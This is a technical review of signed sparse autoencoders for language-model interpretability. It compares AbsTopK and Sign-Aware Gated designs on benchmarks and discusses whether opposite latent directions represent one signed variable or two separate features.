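Six of the seven probing and steering tasks come from SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The scores below are averages over the eight combinations of model and layer, and higher is better for every task.

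| Task | What it tests | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK best in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Removing hazardous biology knowledge but keeping general ability | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 of 8 |
| Absorption | Detecting a word's first letter without other latents taking over some cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8, 1 tie |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting latents so that a classifier stops relying on a misleading cue, such as gender | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 |
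| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting one class's latents without harming classifiers for other classes | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about an entity and leaving its other facts alone | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Sparse probing | Classifying text from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |

Zhu and colleagues write that AbsTopK outperforms both baselines across the whole suite, but by their own scores it has 40 wins, one tie and seven losses. For Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, AbsTopK has the worst absorption score (0.73 against 0.76 and 0.75), and for Qwen3-4B at layer 20 it has the worst probing score (0.81 against 0.84 and 0.83). Outside the two tasks that AbsTopK always wins, its average lead over the better baseline is only 0.01 to 0.02, and the published scores have no error bars.

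The two tasks with clear gains both involve deleting latents. Deleting a signed latent removes both directions along a line from the reconstruction, while deleting one latent of an antipodal pair removes only one. If each method deletes the same number of latents, AbsTopK may remove more of the relevant concept for that reason alone. Zhu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The remaining task is steering toward safer answers. HarmBench tests responses to harmful requests, and higher scores here mean safer behaviour. MMLU is a broad exam used to measure how much general ability the model keeps after steering. The extra baseline, difference-in-means (DiM), takes the average activation on examples with a concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and steers along the result. DiM needs labelled examples, whereas training an autoencoder doesn't.

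| Model and layer (HarmBench / MMLU) | No steering | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK | DiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

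AbsTopK beats both nonnegative autoencoders on both measures in every row. The largest difference is in Gemma's general ability, which drops by about one point with AbsTopK and by three to four points with the other two. AbsTopK performs about as well as DiM. It is safer in one row and less safe in three, and its MMLU scores are equal or up to 0.3 points higher.

Steering does not require a signed autoencoder. A researcher can set a nonnegative latent to −5 by hand, which adds 5 units in the opposite direction. The unlearning task also sets latents to negative values. So if AbsTopK steers better, it is probably because training with signed activations finds more useful directions.

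### Do the dense pairs disappear?

One control for the dense antipodal pairs is to train a signed autoencoder on the same activations and look for pairs again. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues did this with an absolute-value TopK autoencoder and that the dense pairs vanished. The main text of their paper covers JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders and does not describe the control, so the finding here comes from Dorrell's account.

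The result is at least what one would expect. Suppose an AbsTopK dictionary contained both φ and −φ, with matching encoder directions. A token at 5 along φ would give pre-activations of 5 and −5, and AbsTopK would normally keep both because they have the same absolute value. Each would add 5φ, since −5 times −φ is also 5φ, so the reconstruction would be 10φ, twice what it should be. Training could fix this by halving both activations, but the pair would still take up two of the k places. Dropping one of the columns would free a place in the code and a column in the dictionary.

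If the dense pairs vanish, the nonnegativity constraint causes the autoencoder to use two latents instead of one. That would not show whether the language model has a signed variable, a one-sided feature or two mutually exclusive features on the line, because one signed latent could represent any of them.

### The Sign-Aware Gated autoencoder

Wieciech and colleagues start from the Gated autoencoder, a nonnegative design in which one part of each latent, the gate, determines whether the latent is active and another determines how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the activations. The Sign-Aware version extends the gate so that latents can also have negative activations.

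Each latent uses its decoder direction φ as its encoder direction too, and computes t = φ · (x − b). The gate value is π = αt + β, with α positive. Two thresholds, δ₊ and δ₋, then set the latent's state:

- If π > δ₊, the activation is g₊t + m.
- If π < −δ₋, the activation is g₋t − m.
- Otherwise the activation is 0.

The gains g₊ and g₋ are positive scaling factors, and m is a small learned offset. An extra ReLU on each side stops the offset from reversing the activation's sign. Wieciech and colleagues call the whole function Bi-Jump-ReLU.

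Suppose both thresholds, both gains and α equal 1, with no offsets. The Sign-Aware latent then gives the earlier tokens at 5, 2.5, 0 and −5 along φ activations equal to those positions. The L1 pair with λ = 1 gave 4, 1.5, 0 and 4, the last on the negative side. A token at 0.7 activates neither design. The Sign-Aware latent therefore keeps the dead zone but removes the shrinkage.

The loss has three terms:

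‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (total overshoot) + λ_aux · ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The overshoot is how far each gate value lies beyond its positive or negative threshold, summed over all latents. The third term, the auxiliary loss, measures the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which uses each latent's overshoot as its activation, with a minus sign for the negative side. This term holds the decoder and bias fixed, so it trains only the gate.

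The gate needs the auxiliary loss because its output is binary and therefore flat almost everywhere. The ordinary reconstruction error gives it little or no gradient for opening, while the sparsity penalty keeps pushing it shut. In an ablation on Pythia-1B, removing the auxiliary loss left about two active latents per token at every setting of λ, and 98% of latents were dead (they never fired).

The two thresholds are unnecessary, because a gate with a single threshold θ opens on exactly the same tokens if θ is the average of δ₊ and δ₋ and β is lowered by half their difference. Using one gain for both sides changed R², the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, by only 0.0015. Wieciech and colleagues therefore recommend one threshold and one gain per latent.

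### How many pairs make it worthwhile?

If a fraction p of the H features form exactly opposite pairs, the signed dictionary has (1 − p)H latents for the unpaired features and pH/2 for the pairs, for a total width of H(1 − p/2).

The saving has a cost, because each Sign-Aware latent has three more parameters than a Gated one: two thresholds and a second gain. A Gated latent has about d parameters, one for each entry of its decoder direction. The signed dictionary has fewer parameters in total if

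H(1 − p/2)(d + 3) < Hd

Expanding this gives 3 < (p/2)(d + 3), or

p > 6/(d + 3)

Both models in the benchmark have d = 2,048, so the break-even share is 6/2,051, or about 0.29%. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that is 96 features in 48 pairs. Merging the pairs removes 48 latents with about 2,051 parameters each, or roughly 98,000 parameters, which is about as many as are added by giving every latent three extra parameters. With one threshold and one gain, the break-even share falls to 0.10%.

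This break-even point is low because three numbers is very little next to 2,048, and exceeding it may save few parameters. The generous guess of 60 dense pairs in a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B amounts to 0.73% of features, which is well above break-even. The net saving would still be only about 0.2% of the parameters, and that assumes training merges every pair.

### A test with known signed axes

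Wieciech and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew the true variables. They drew 128 random directions in 512 dimensions. Each direction was active on 5% of samples. When active, it had a positive value 70% of the time and a negative value otherwise. The positive values were typically larger in magnitude than the negative ones. They then added a little random noise to every coordinate.

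| Autoencoder | Latents | Mean squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, nonnegative | 128 | 0.01298 | 9.4 |
| Gated, nonnegative | 256 | 0.00996 | 9.2 |
| Signed, with L1 shrinkage | 128 | 0.01109 | 8.8 |
| Sign-Aware Gated | 128 | 0.00996 | 9.2 |

An autoencoder with 128 signed latents has the same error as one with 256 nonnegative latents, to within 0.1%. The match is less precise than it looks, because both errors are already at the noise variance of 0.01 per coordinate, and neither autoencoder can do much better than that.

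The nonnegative autoencoder with 128 latents has an error 0.0030 above the floor, close to the roughly 0.0033 per coordinate that the negative values contribute to the data's variance around zero. It therefore seems to have used its latents for the positive sides and lost nearly all of the negative ones. This is consistent with its estimated strengths, which carry almost no usable information about the size of a variable when it is negative.

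The signed autoencoder with L1 shrinkage also has one latent per axis, but its activations are about 20% too small. The gated design fixed this, but allowing negative values did not.

In a second artificial test, Wieciech and colleagues placed 16 opposite pairs of features in a two-dimensional plane and varied how many pairs were active at once. Merging mostly failed when two or more were active, with fewer than 5% of the pairs ending up with a single latent that tracked both sides. The test is severe, because in a plane many different combinations of two directions add up to the same point. Still, Wieciech and colleagues do not claim that the result of one latent per pair extends to realistic amounts of superposition.

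### Half the width on two language models

The main benchmark uses the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In each, Wieciech and colleagues recorded the attention output, the MLP (feed-forward network) output and the residual stream, which gives six sites. They compared a 16,384-latent Sign-Aware autoencoder with Gated autoencoders that had 32,768 and 16,384 latents, all averaging 64 active latents. Each entry below is the Sign-Aware result minus the Gated result, averaged over three training runs.

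| Site | R², against 32,768 | Dead share, against 32,768 | R², against 16,384 | Dead share, against 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia, residual | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
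| SmolLM3, residual | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

The signed autoencoder reconstructs MLP outputs better, does about as well on Pythia's residual stream, and does worse at the other three sites. The gaps at those three sites are small with 64 active latents but grow as more latents are active, reaching 0.011 on Pythia's attention output and 0.025 on SmolLM3's. On SmolLM3's residual stream, it also has more dead latents than the Gated autoencoder of the same width.

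At equal width, Wieciech and colleagues' signed dictionary improves R² over the nonnegative one by 0.017 and 0.013 on MLP outputs and by little or nothing elsewhere. This comparison is more useful than the one they emphasize, in which a half-width signed dictionary matches a full-width nonnegative one. Matching the wider dictionary is an easy test, because their results imply that a half-width nonnegative dictionary matches it too. Subtracting one comparison from the other shows that doubling the Gated autoencoder's width, which added 16,384 columns, changed R² by between −0.009 and +0.001.

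Another reason to attribute those gains to training is that the full-width Gated autoencoder could in principle copy the half-width signed one by using opposite pairs. It did worse on MLP outputs because most of its latents were dead (in Pythia, 74% never fired). Signed latents may be easier to keep alive because each can become active in two ways, but a nonnegative autoencoder with a better remedy for dead latents might close some of the gap.

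The benchmark also included AbsTopK, which had no dead latents on Pythia's MLP output. But with 32,768 latents, its R² there was 0.666, lower than that of the nonnegative Gated autoencoder (0.711) and the Sign-Aware autoencoder of the same width (0.741). So at this site, allowing negative activations did not make up for AbsTopK's other differences from the gated designs, including a separate encoder matrix.

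### The collapse at full width

The Sign-Aware autoencoder with 32,768 latents reconstructed SmolLM3's residual stream very poorly. At 64 active latents its average R² was −0.006, no better than predicting the mean activation for every token, and at its worst setting the R² was −4.26. Every other autoencoder reached at least 0.99 on that site.

In the training records that Wieciech and colleagues report, the failure typically began within about ten steps of unfreezing the thresholds, which they keep frozen early in training. They also tried starting the thresholds at a different time or using a weaker auxiliary loss, but all 12 new runs with these changes collapsed.

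The half-width autoencoder probably avoided the collapse because it reset the thresholds of dead latents whenever training revived them, not because it was smaller. It was the only reported run to use these resets. Half-width pilot runs without them were also unstable. No run with the resets collapsed at either width, although a few full-width pilots with them got worse during training. Wieciech and colleagues recommend the resets and a small initial threshold.

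### Latents that are active on both sides

If signed latents represent signed variables, many of them should take both positive and negative values. Wieciech and colleagues counted a latent as two-sided if it was positive on at least 32 held-out tokens and negative on at least 32 others, with enough variation on each side to estimate a scale.

The share of two-sided latents ranged from 0.039 to 0.767, depending on the site and width. Even the lowest share is 13 times the break-even share of 0.0029. It came from the autoencoder that collapsed, the full-width one on SmolLM3's residual stream, so it may partly reflect the failed training. The highest came from the half-width autoencoder on SmolLM3's MLP output. Pythia's half-width autoencoders had shares of 0.283 on the MLP output and 0.481 on the residual stream.

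It would be tempting to conclude that up to three quarters of the features in a language model are signed variables. Wieciech and colleagues say that the share is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true rate, because it can be wrong in both directions:

- It is too high if a latent uses its two sides for unrelated features.
- It is too low if training represents a signed variable with two latents instead of merging them.
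- It is also too low if one side is very rare. A latent that is negative on one token in 100,000 would need about 3.2 million tokens to reach the minimum of 32.

The count measures how much of the dictionary's capacity is in use, and the width argument depends on that quantity. But the count is a property of the autoencoder, and the share can change with the dictionary's width or training settings, even for the same language model.

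### What a signed code gives up

Allowing negative activations brings back the sign-flip ambiguity, so matching latents between two dictionaries requires comparing absolute cosines. The usual practice of labelling a latent from its most active tokens also needs to change, because the tokens with the most negative activations may be about something else.

A signed latent can also hold two features that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two equally important features never occur together, and their directions have cosine similarity c, which is zero or negative. The best single direction for both lies along the difference between them. Wieciech and colleagues show that the share of the features' squared length it fails to capture is

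(1 + c)/2

| Cosine similarity of the two features | Share lost |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.9 | 5% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |

Exactly opposite features can share a latent with no loss. When perpendicular features share one, the loss is one half, the same as representing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other, so sharing gains nothing by this measure. At angles in between, sharing can help when columns are scarce, especially if other active latents correct some of the error.

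The formula depends only on the angle between the two features, not on what they mean. One latent from Pythia's attention output activates with one sign for the name "Parent Revolution" and with the other for media outlets that Murdoch owns. These look like two topics sharing a column, though they could be the ends of an axis that is hard to name.

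## One signed variable or two separate features

When a signed latent activates on two unrelated topics, the autoencoder may have forced them together. But the language model itself could have stored the two topics in opposite directions. The activations would then lie on both sides of the origin along one line, as they do for a signed variable, even though the model has two separate features.

### How a network stores two features on one line

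Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this when they have more features than dimensions. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Every feature is one-sided, since it is zero on most inputs and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The features are only random numbers, so no two are opposite in meaning.

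Suppose there are two features and one dimension, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then

h = x₁ − x₂

x₁′ = ReLU(h), x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs exactly. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. The ReLU sets it to zero, so storing the features in opposite directions causes no reconstruction error as long as only one of them is active.

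If both features are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Each output is too low by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In general, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values.

This is a large error but a rare one. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25%. The main alternative is to store the first feature exactly and always output the average value of the second. The average squared errors are:

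| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Opposite directions | Second feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.083 |

With these weights, storing the two features in opposite directions is better until each is active on about 57% of inputs. If the second feature has only a tenth of the weight in the loss, the limit falls to 16%. Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a range of importances and densities and found the same kind of abrupt switch between not storing the second feature and storing it opposite the first.

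The arrangement also appears in larger networks. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed close to one half over a wide range of sparsity. At exactly one half, the 30 dimensions hold 60 features in 30 opposite pairs. Sparser features form shapes such as pentagons, which give each feature only two fifths of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this regular geometry is specific to their small networks.

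Features that never occur together are especially likely to end up in opposite directions. In networks with two dimensions and two pairs of features, training put the features in each pair in opposite directions if they never occurred together and at right angles if they always did.

Whether two features are stored in opposite directions can even depend on a third feature. Five equally common features in two dimensions form a pentagon, in which no two directions are exactly opposite. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped storing it, and the other four formed two opposite pairs, although nothing about those four features had changed.

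In the small artificial networks of a later paper, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the network's own features 0 and 5 also point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9999. The better of two sparse autoencoders has only one latent along the line they share. That latent fires whenever feature 0 is active and never for feature 5, but a comparison by absolute cosine counts both features as recovered. So a network can store two features in opposite directions without the autoencoder having an antipodal pair of latents for them.

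### Why the activations cannot settle the question

For any signed variable s that one model stores along a direction φ, a second model could instead store two one-sided features, A along φ and B along −φ. If A is the positive part of s, max(s, 0), and B is the negative part, max(−s, 0), then A and B are never active together. The second model's value along φ is A − B, which equals s on every token.

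If the two models are otherwise the same, their activation vectors are identical, and so are any dictionaries trained on them with the same settings, random start and token order. Using a wider dictionary, a different sparsity penalty or a signed code would therefore not distinguish the two models. Dorrell's rule for one latent or two cannot distinguish them either, since it depends only on how the values are distributed.

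Wieciech and colleagues unintentionally illustrate that both descriptions can fit the same kind of data. One of their artificial datasets has signed variables, each positive or negative when active. Another has pairs of mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. The two datasets differ only in details such as the number of dimensions. For the second dataset, they even define a signed "true" value for each pair, positive when one feature is active and negative when the other is.

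Occasional overlap between A and B is not enough to distinguish two separate features from one signed variable. A token with A at 0.8 and B at 0.5 lies at 0.3 on their shared axis, and a signed variable can also equal 0.3. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know from the text that both concepts were present.

The argument requires the two directions to be exactly opposite. If their cosine is −0.95, the second direction has a component perpendicular to the first of about 31% of its length, so the data bends at the origin. A consistent bend is some evidence for two features, but a single variable that the model stores along a slight curve would also produce one.

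### Tests that use more than the activations

| Test | One signed variable | Two separate features | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the values along the line | Often spread continuously through the origin | Heaped at the origin, with some values on each side | Partly, for signed latents |
| Find texts that contain both concepts | No token can have both values | The two values partly cancel, and the weaker concept is lost | Apparently only on artificial data |
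| Push a token's value past the origin | The same effect continues | One effect ends and an unrelated one begins | Yes, with mixed results |
| Examine what later layers read | Some components respond across the origin | Each component responds on one side | Apparently not for these pairs |

The concentration of inputs at the origin is the easiest of these to check. If two independent features are each active on 5% of inputs, both are exactly zero on 90.25% of them. In a real model, small contributions from other features would blur this into a narrow peak, which may not be at the autoencoder's bias. A peak doesn't prove that there are two features, because a signed variable that is rarely active also produces a peak.

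Wieciech and colleagues measured something close to this on held-out text. The dead zones of their signed latents are wide, with a median width of 6.7 to 11.7 standard deviations of the gate value, depending on the site. Only about 2 to 6 tokens in 10,000 fall very close to a threshold, so most tokens are well inside the dead zone and a few are well outside it. Rare features would produce this pattern, but so would rare signed variables, and the average latent in these dictionaries is active on only 0.4% of tokens.

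The plot would be more informative for the dense pairs in Gemma 2. Sun and colleagues already computed projections onto the decoder directions of dense latents to find which latents track position. A histogram of the same projections would show whether the values for a pair run smoothly from one latent's range into the other's. If they do, the pair is unlikely to represent two sparse features, although it could still represent two features that are active on most tokens.

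Texts that contain both concepts would test the prediction that the stronger feature hides the weaker one. Suppose a pair has one latent for sports injuries and another for planets and stars. A passage about a footballer who tears a ligament during an eclipse should activate both latents less than passages about either topic alone. If the model mentions both topics without difficulty in its continuation, it probably also stores at least one of them elsewhere.

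The closest published experiment uses artificial data. Wieciech and colleagues started with pairs of features that never occur together and gradually made them independent. As they did, the share of pairs that one signed latent could represent gradually fell. This shows that co-occurrence affects what an autoencoder learns, but the experiment has no language model whose behaviour could be tested.

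Later layers could provide the best evidence, because they determine how the model uses a value. In the small network with W = (1, −1), one output responds only when h is positive and the other only when h is negative. A neuron in a real model whose response starts at h = −0.3 and grows until h = 0.8 would treat values on both sides of the origin as different amounts of one quantity. If every neuron that reads the line has its threshold at the origin or further out, two separate features become more likely.

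### Opposite meanings and opposite directions in Gemma Scope

The forum study that found opposite directions to be unrelated in meaning used dictionaries for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers chose 20 pairs of concepts with opposite meanings from the latents' automatically generated labels and compared the matching latents' directions in both the encoder and the decoder. The average cosine similarity was close to that of 20 random pairs.

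They also searched the decoder for the most nearly opposite directions. The ten most opposite pairs had cosines from −0.99 to −0.92 at layer 10 and from −0.99 to −0.96 at layer 20, far beyond the −0.12 or so expected from random directions. Their labels rarely had anything to do with each other:

| Layer | Cosine | Label of one latent | Label of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in titles and phrases | Questions about measurements and conversions |
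| 10 | −0.962 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies and their influence on life |
| 20 | −0.992 | The beginning of a text | Technical jargon and programming terms |
| 20 | −0.975 | Names of people and entities | Structured data such as lists |

These pairs are what we would expect if the model stored unrelated features in opposite directions. But the same search also found pairs with nearly the same direction, and their labels were usually unrelated too. At layer 10, for example, a latent for weather and a latent for scientific terminology have a cosine of 0.92. If the labels omit what two nearly parallel latents have in common, they could also omit what two opposite latents share.

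The label "beginning of a text" suggests how a pair could represent one graded quantity and still get labels that look unrelated. If the layer 20 pair in the table tracks distance from the start of the input, one latent would activate most strongly on the first few tokens, and an automatic label would describe them correctly. Its partner would activate most strongly on late tokens, and its label would describe whatever those tokens were about. This explanation is a guess, but plotting the activations against position would quickly test it.

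The finding that opposites such as "happy" and "sad" do not point in opposite directions also does not rule out a signed variable. A happy passage and a sad one are both about emotion. Let e be a direction for emotional content, and let v be a direction of equal length, at right angles to e, for how pleasant the emotion is. A latent for happiness could have direction e + v and one for sadness e − v. Their dot product is ‖e‖² − ‖v‖² = 0, so the latents are at right angles even though the model has a signed variable along v.

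The study's steering experiment fits this picture. The researchers added the "happy" and "sad" directions at layer 20, in various combinations, while the model answered "How are you?". Another language model compared 20 replies per combination with unsteered ones:

| Edit | Replies steered toward sadness | Replies not steered |
|---|---|---|
| Add "sad" | 8 | 5 |
| Subtract "happy" | 2 | 15 |
| Subtract "happy" and add "sad" | 12 | 6 |

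Subtracting "happy" pushes the model's activation past the origin along that direction, but it rarely makes the reply sad. So "happy" behaves like a one-sided feature, and its negative is not sadness. In the hypothetical picture, subtracting e + v and adding e − v gives −2v, so the emotional content e cancels and only the change in pleasantness remains. The combined edit produced the largest number of sad replies, but it is also longer than either of the other edits, which might be enough to explain the result, and 20 replies per combination is a small sample.

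### The blinded audit

Wieciech and colleagues tested more systematically whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. They sampled 150 two-sided latents from their half-width signed autoencoders, 25 at each of six sites, with different firing rates and different balances between positive and negative activations.

For each latent, they prepared 12 passages for the positive side and 12 for the negative side. Eight of the 12 had the strongest activations, and four were random passages on which that side was active. Each passage highlighted the activating token but gave no activation values. Two frontier language models, working independently, described each side and then classified the relation between them as:

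- opposite in meaning
- related but not opposite
- unrelated
- unclear

The judges did not know which autoencoder an item came from. The controls were 30 random pairings of sides from different latents, 30 signed latents from AbsTopK and 30 nearly opposite pairs from a nonnegative Gated autoencoder. In another 12 items, both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, to measure how often the judges would recognise that two sets belonged together. Ten calibration items had known answers.

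| Items | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware latents | 64% |
| Random pairings | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Nearly opposite Gated pairs | 63% |

Of the 135 Sign-Aware latents on which the audit reached a consensus, two (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%) had opposite meanings on their two sides. None of the random pairings did. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their latents would do better than random pairings, and the data did not support it.

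One of the few exceptions was a latent from Pythia's residual stream. Both judges described it as separating concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

The audit is a limited measure of what the language model represents. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They labelled all four clear examples of opposites correctly, but saw no relation in a quarter of the items that came from a single side of one latent. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the two-sided latents. If both opposites are among these roughly 50 latents, they make up about 4% of the group, which is still low.

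The sample of Gated pairs is also small. If 5% of such pairs had opposite meanings, a sample of 30 would contain none about a fifth of the time. These pairs come from different models and a different kind of autoencoder than the dense pairs in Gemma 2, so the audit is weak evidence about pairs that track position or entropy.

The two kinds of latent may also fail the audit for different reasons. A signed autoencoder can save a column by putting two features in one latent, even if their directions are not quite opposite. Wieciech and colleagues write that training joins whichever features exclude each other most often, and does not favor joining concepts that people consider opposites. A nonnegative autoencoder uses two columns for two latents whether or not they are opposite, so the direction of each is more likely to come from the activations. Unrelated meanings in a truly opposite nonnegative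 pair are therefore better evidence that the language model itself stores unrelated features on one line.

### Pushing latents in both directions

Wieciech and colleagues also changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's predictions. They used 146 of the 150 audited latents, along with the 30 AbsTopK latents and 30 Gated pairs. If a latent has activation a and decoder direction φ, setting its activation to a* changes the vector to

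x + (a* − a)φ

For each latent, they tried seven values of a*, from strongly negative to strongly positive within its usual range, on 12 held-out passages where the latent was active. For the most negative and most positive values, they recorded how much the log-probability of every vocabulary token changed. The sign-consistency score is the negative of the correlation between these two lists of changes. It is 1 if the negative edit exactly reverses the effect of the positive one, and −1 if both edits have the same effect.

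| What they edited | Sign-consistency score |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware latents | 0.52 to 0.97, average 0.83 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, same edit size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Nearly opposite Gated pairs | −0.71 to −0.38 |

SmolLM3's attention output had the lowest Sign-Aware score, 0.52, and the other five sites scored at least 0.80. The effect also grew steadily with the size of the edit. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a signed latent is one control that works in both directions and that an "opposite" pair is not.

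To see what the score measures, split the effect of each edit into a part that reverses when the edit reverses and a part that stays the same. Let R and S be the variances of these parts across the vocabulary. If the parts are uncorrelated,

score = (R − S)/(R + S)

A score of 0.83 means R is about 11 times S. At −0.4, R is less than half of S, so most of the effect is the same whichever way the researcher pushes. General damage to the activation vector would produce this pattern, and Wieciech and colleagues interpret the random directions this way.

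Having one latent instead of two can't by itself explain the difference between signed latents and Gated pairs. If the directions in a pair are exactly opposite, turning up one latent adds φ and turning up the other adds −φ. A signed latent along φ would produce the same two edits, and the language model receives only the edits, not the dictionary they came from. The low scores must come from the particular directions or the sizes of the edits.

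One possible cause is that the pairs are not opposite enough. At a cosine of −0.9, the second direction has a component perpendicular to the first that is 44% of its length, and this component can have its own effects. Another possible cause is that many of the Gated pairs lie along directions the model hardly uses.

A high score does not show that a latent represents one variable. A small enough edit has an approximately linear effect, so reversing the edit approximately reverses the effect. The last step of a language model is also linear, apart from rescaling. Suppose a model stores legal language along φ and cooking along −φ, and each direction raises the logits of its own vocabulary. Adding φ may then raise the logits of legal words and lower those of cooking words, and adding −φ may do the reverse. The score would be close to 1 even though the features are unrelated.

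Two separate features on one line could explain why the same latents do so well in this experiment and so badly in the audit. The edits show that the model's output depends on these directions in a regular way, and the audit suggests that the texts on the two sides usually have little in common.

### How typical is the AbsTopK example?

Zhu and colleagues argue that a signed latent can represent a pair of contrasting concepts, and one of their latents responds in opposite ways to "man" and "woman". But their test does not show whether "king", "sister" or "table" would also activate it, so the latent may represent something other than gender.

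The audit sampled AbsTopK latents and used judges who did not know where the latents came from, so it is better evidence about the typical latent than one chosen example. Wieciech and colleagues trained their own AbsTopK autoencoders on different language models, so the audit was not a replication. Most latents in their full-width autoencoders used both signs, with at least 98% counting as two-sided at five sites and 60% at the sixth. If two-sided activity usually meant opposed concepts, the judges should have found many latents with opposed concepts.

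A simpler reason for so much two-sided activity is that the projections of activation vectors onto almost any direction vary in both directions, and AbsTopK keeps whichever are largest in absolute value. The better reconstruction and steering scores that Zhu and colleagues report do not require opposed concepts either, since a latent that holds two unrelated features can still be useful.

### Can a variable have no name?

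A pair can fail the audit and still represent one signed variable. The audit tests whether a reader can name opposite meanings from short passages, whereas a signed variable is defined by how the language model uses the line. For example, the tokens that activate the entropy pair in Gemma 2 have no obvious theme, but the pair's combined activation correlates with output entropy, which researchers can measure.

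Human colour vision provides a similar case. One channel signals the difference between the responses of two types of cone cell, and people call its two ends reddish and greenish. Red and green are not opposites in meaning the way hot and cold are. Someone shown a few objects from each end, such as tomatoes and grass, without knowing what the channel measures might conclude that it stored two unrelated categories.

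Even if one name fits both latents in a pair, they may be separate features. A language model could detect praise and criticism with separate mechanisms and store the results in opposite directions. Any judge would call the two latents opposites, but a text containing both praise and criticism would show that they are separate features if the model registered each one before they cancelled along their shared line.

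For an unnamed axis, a more useful test is whether a rule learned on one side of the origin also works on the other. With a position pair, for example, a researcher could take tokens that activate only one latent and fit the relation between their projection and their distance from the start of the text. If the fit also predicts distances for tokens on the other latent's side, the two latents probably represent one quantity. If it doesn't, there could be two features or one variable that the model stores unevenly, and the next step would be to examine which later components read each side.
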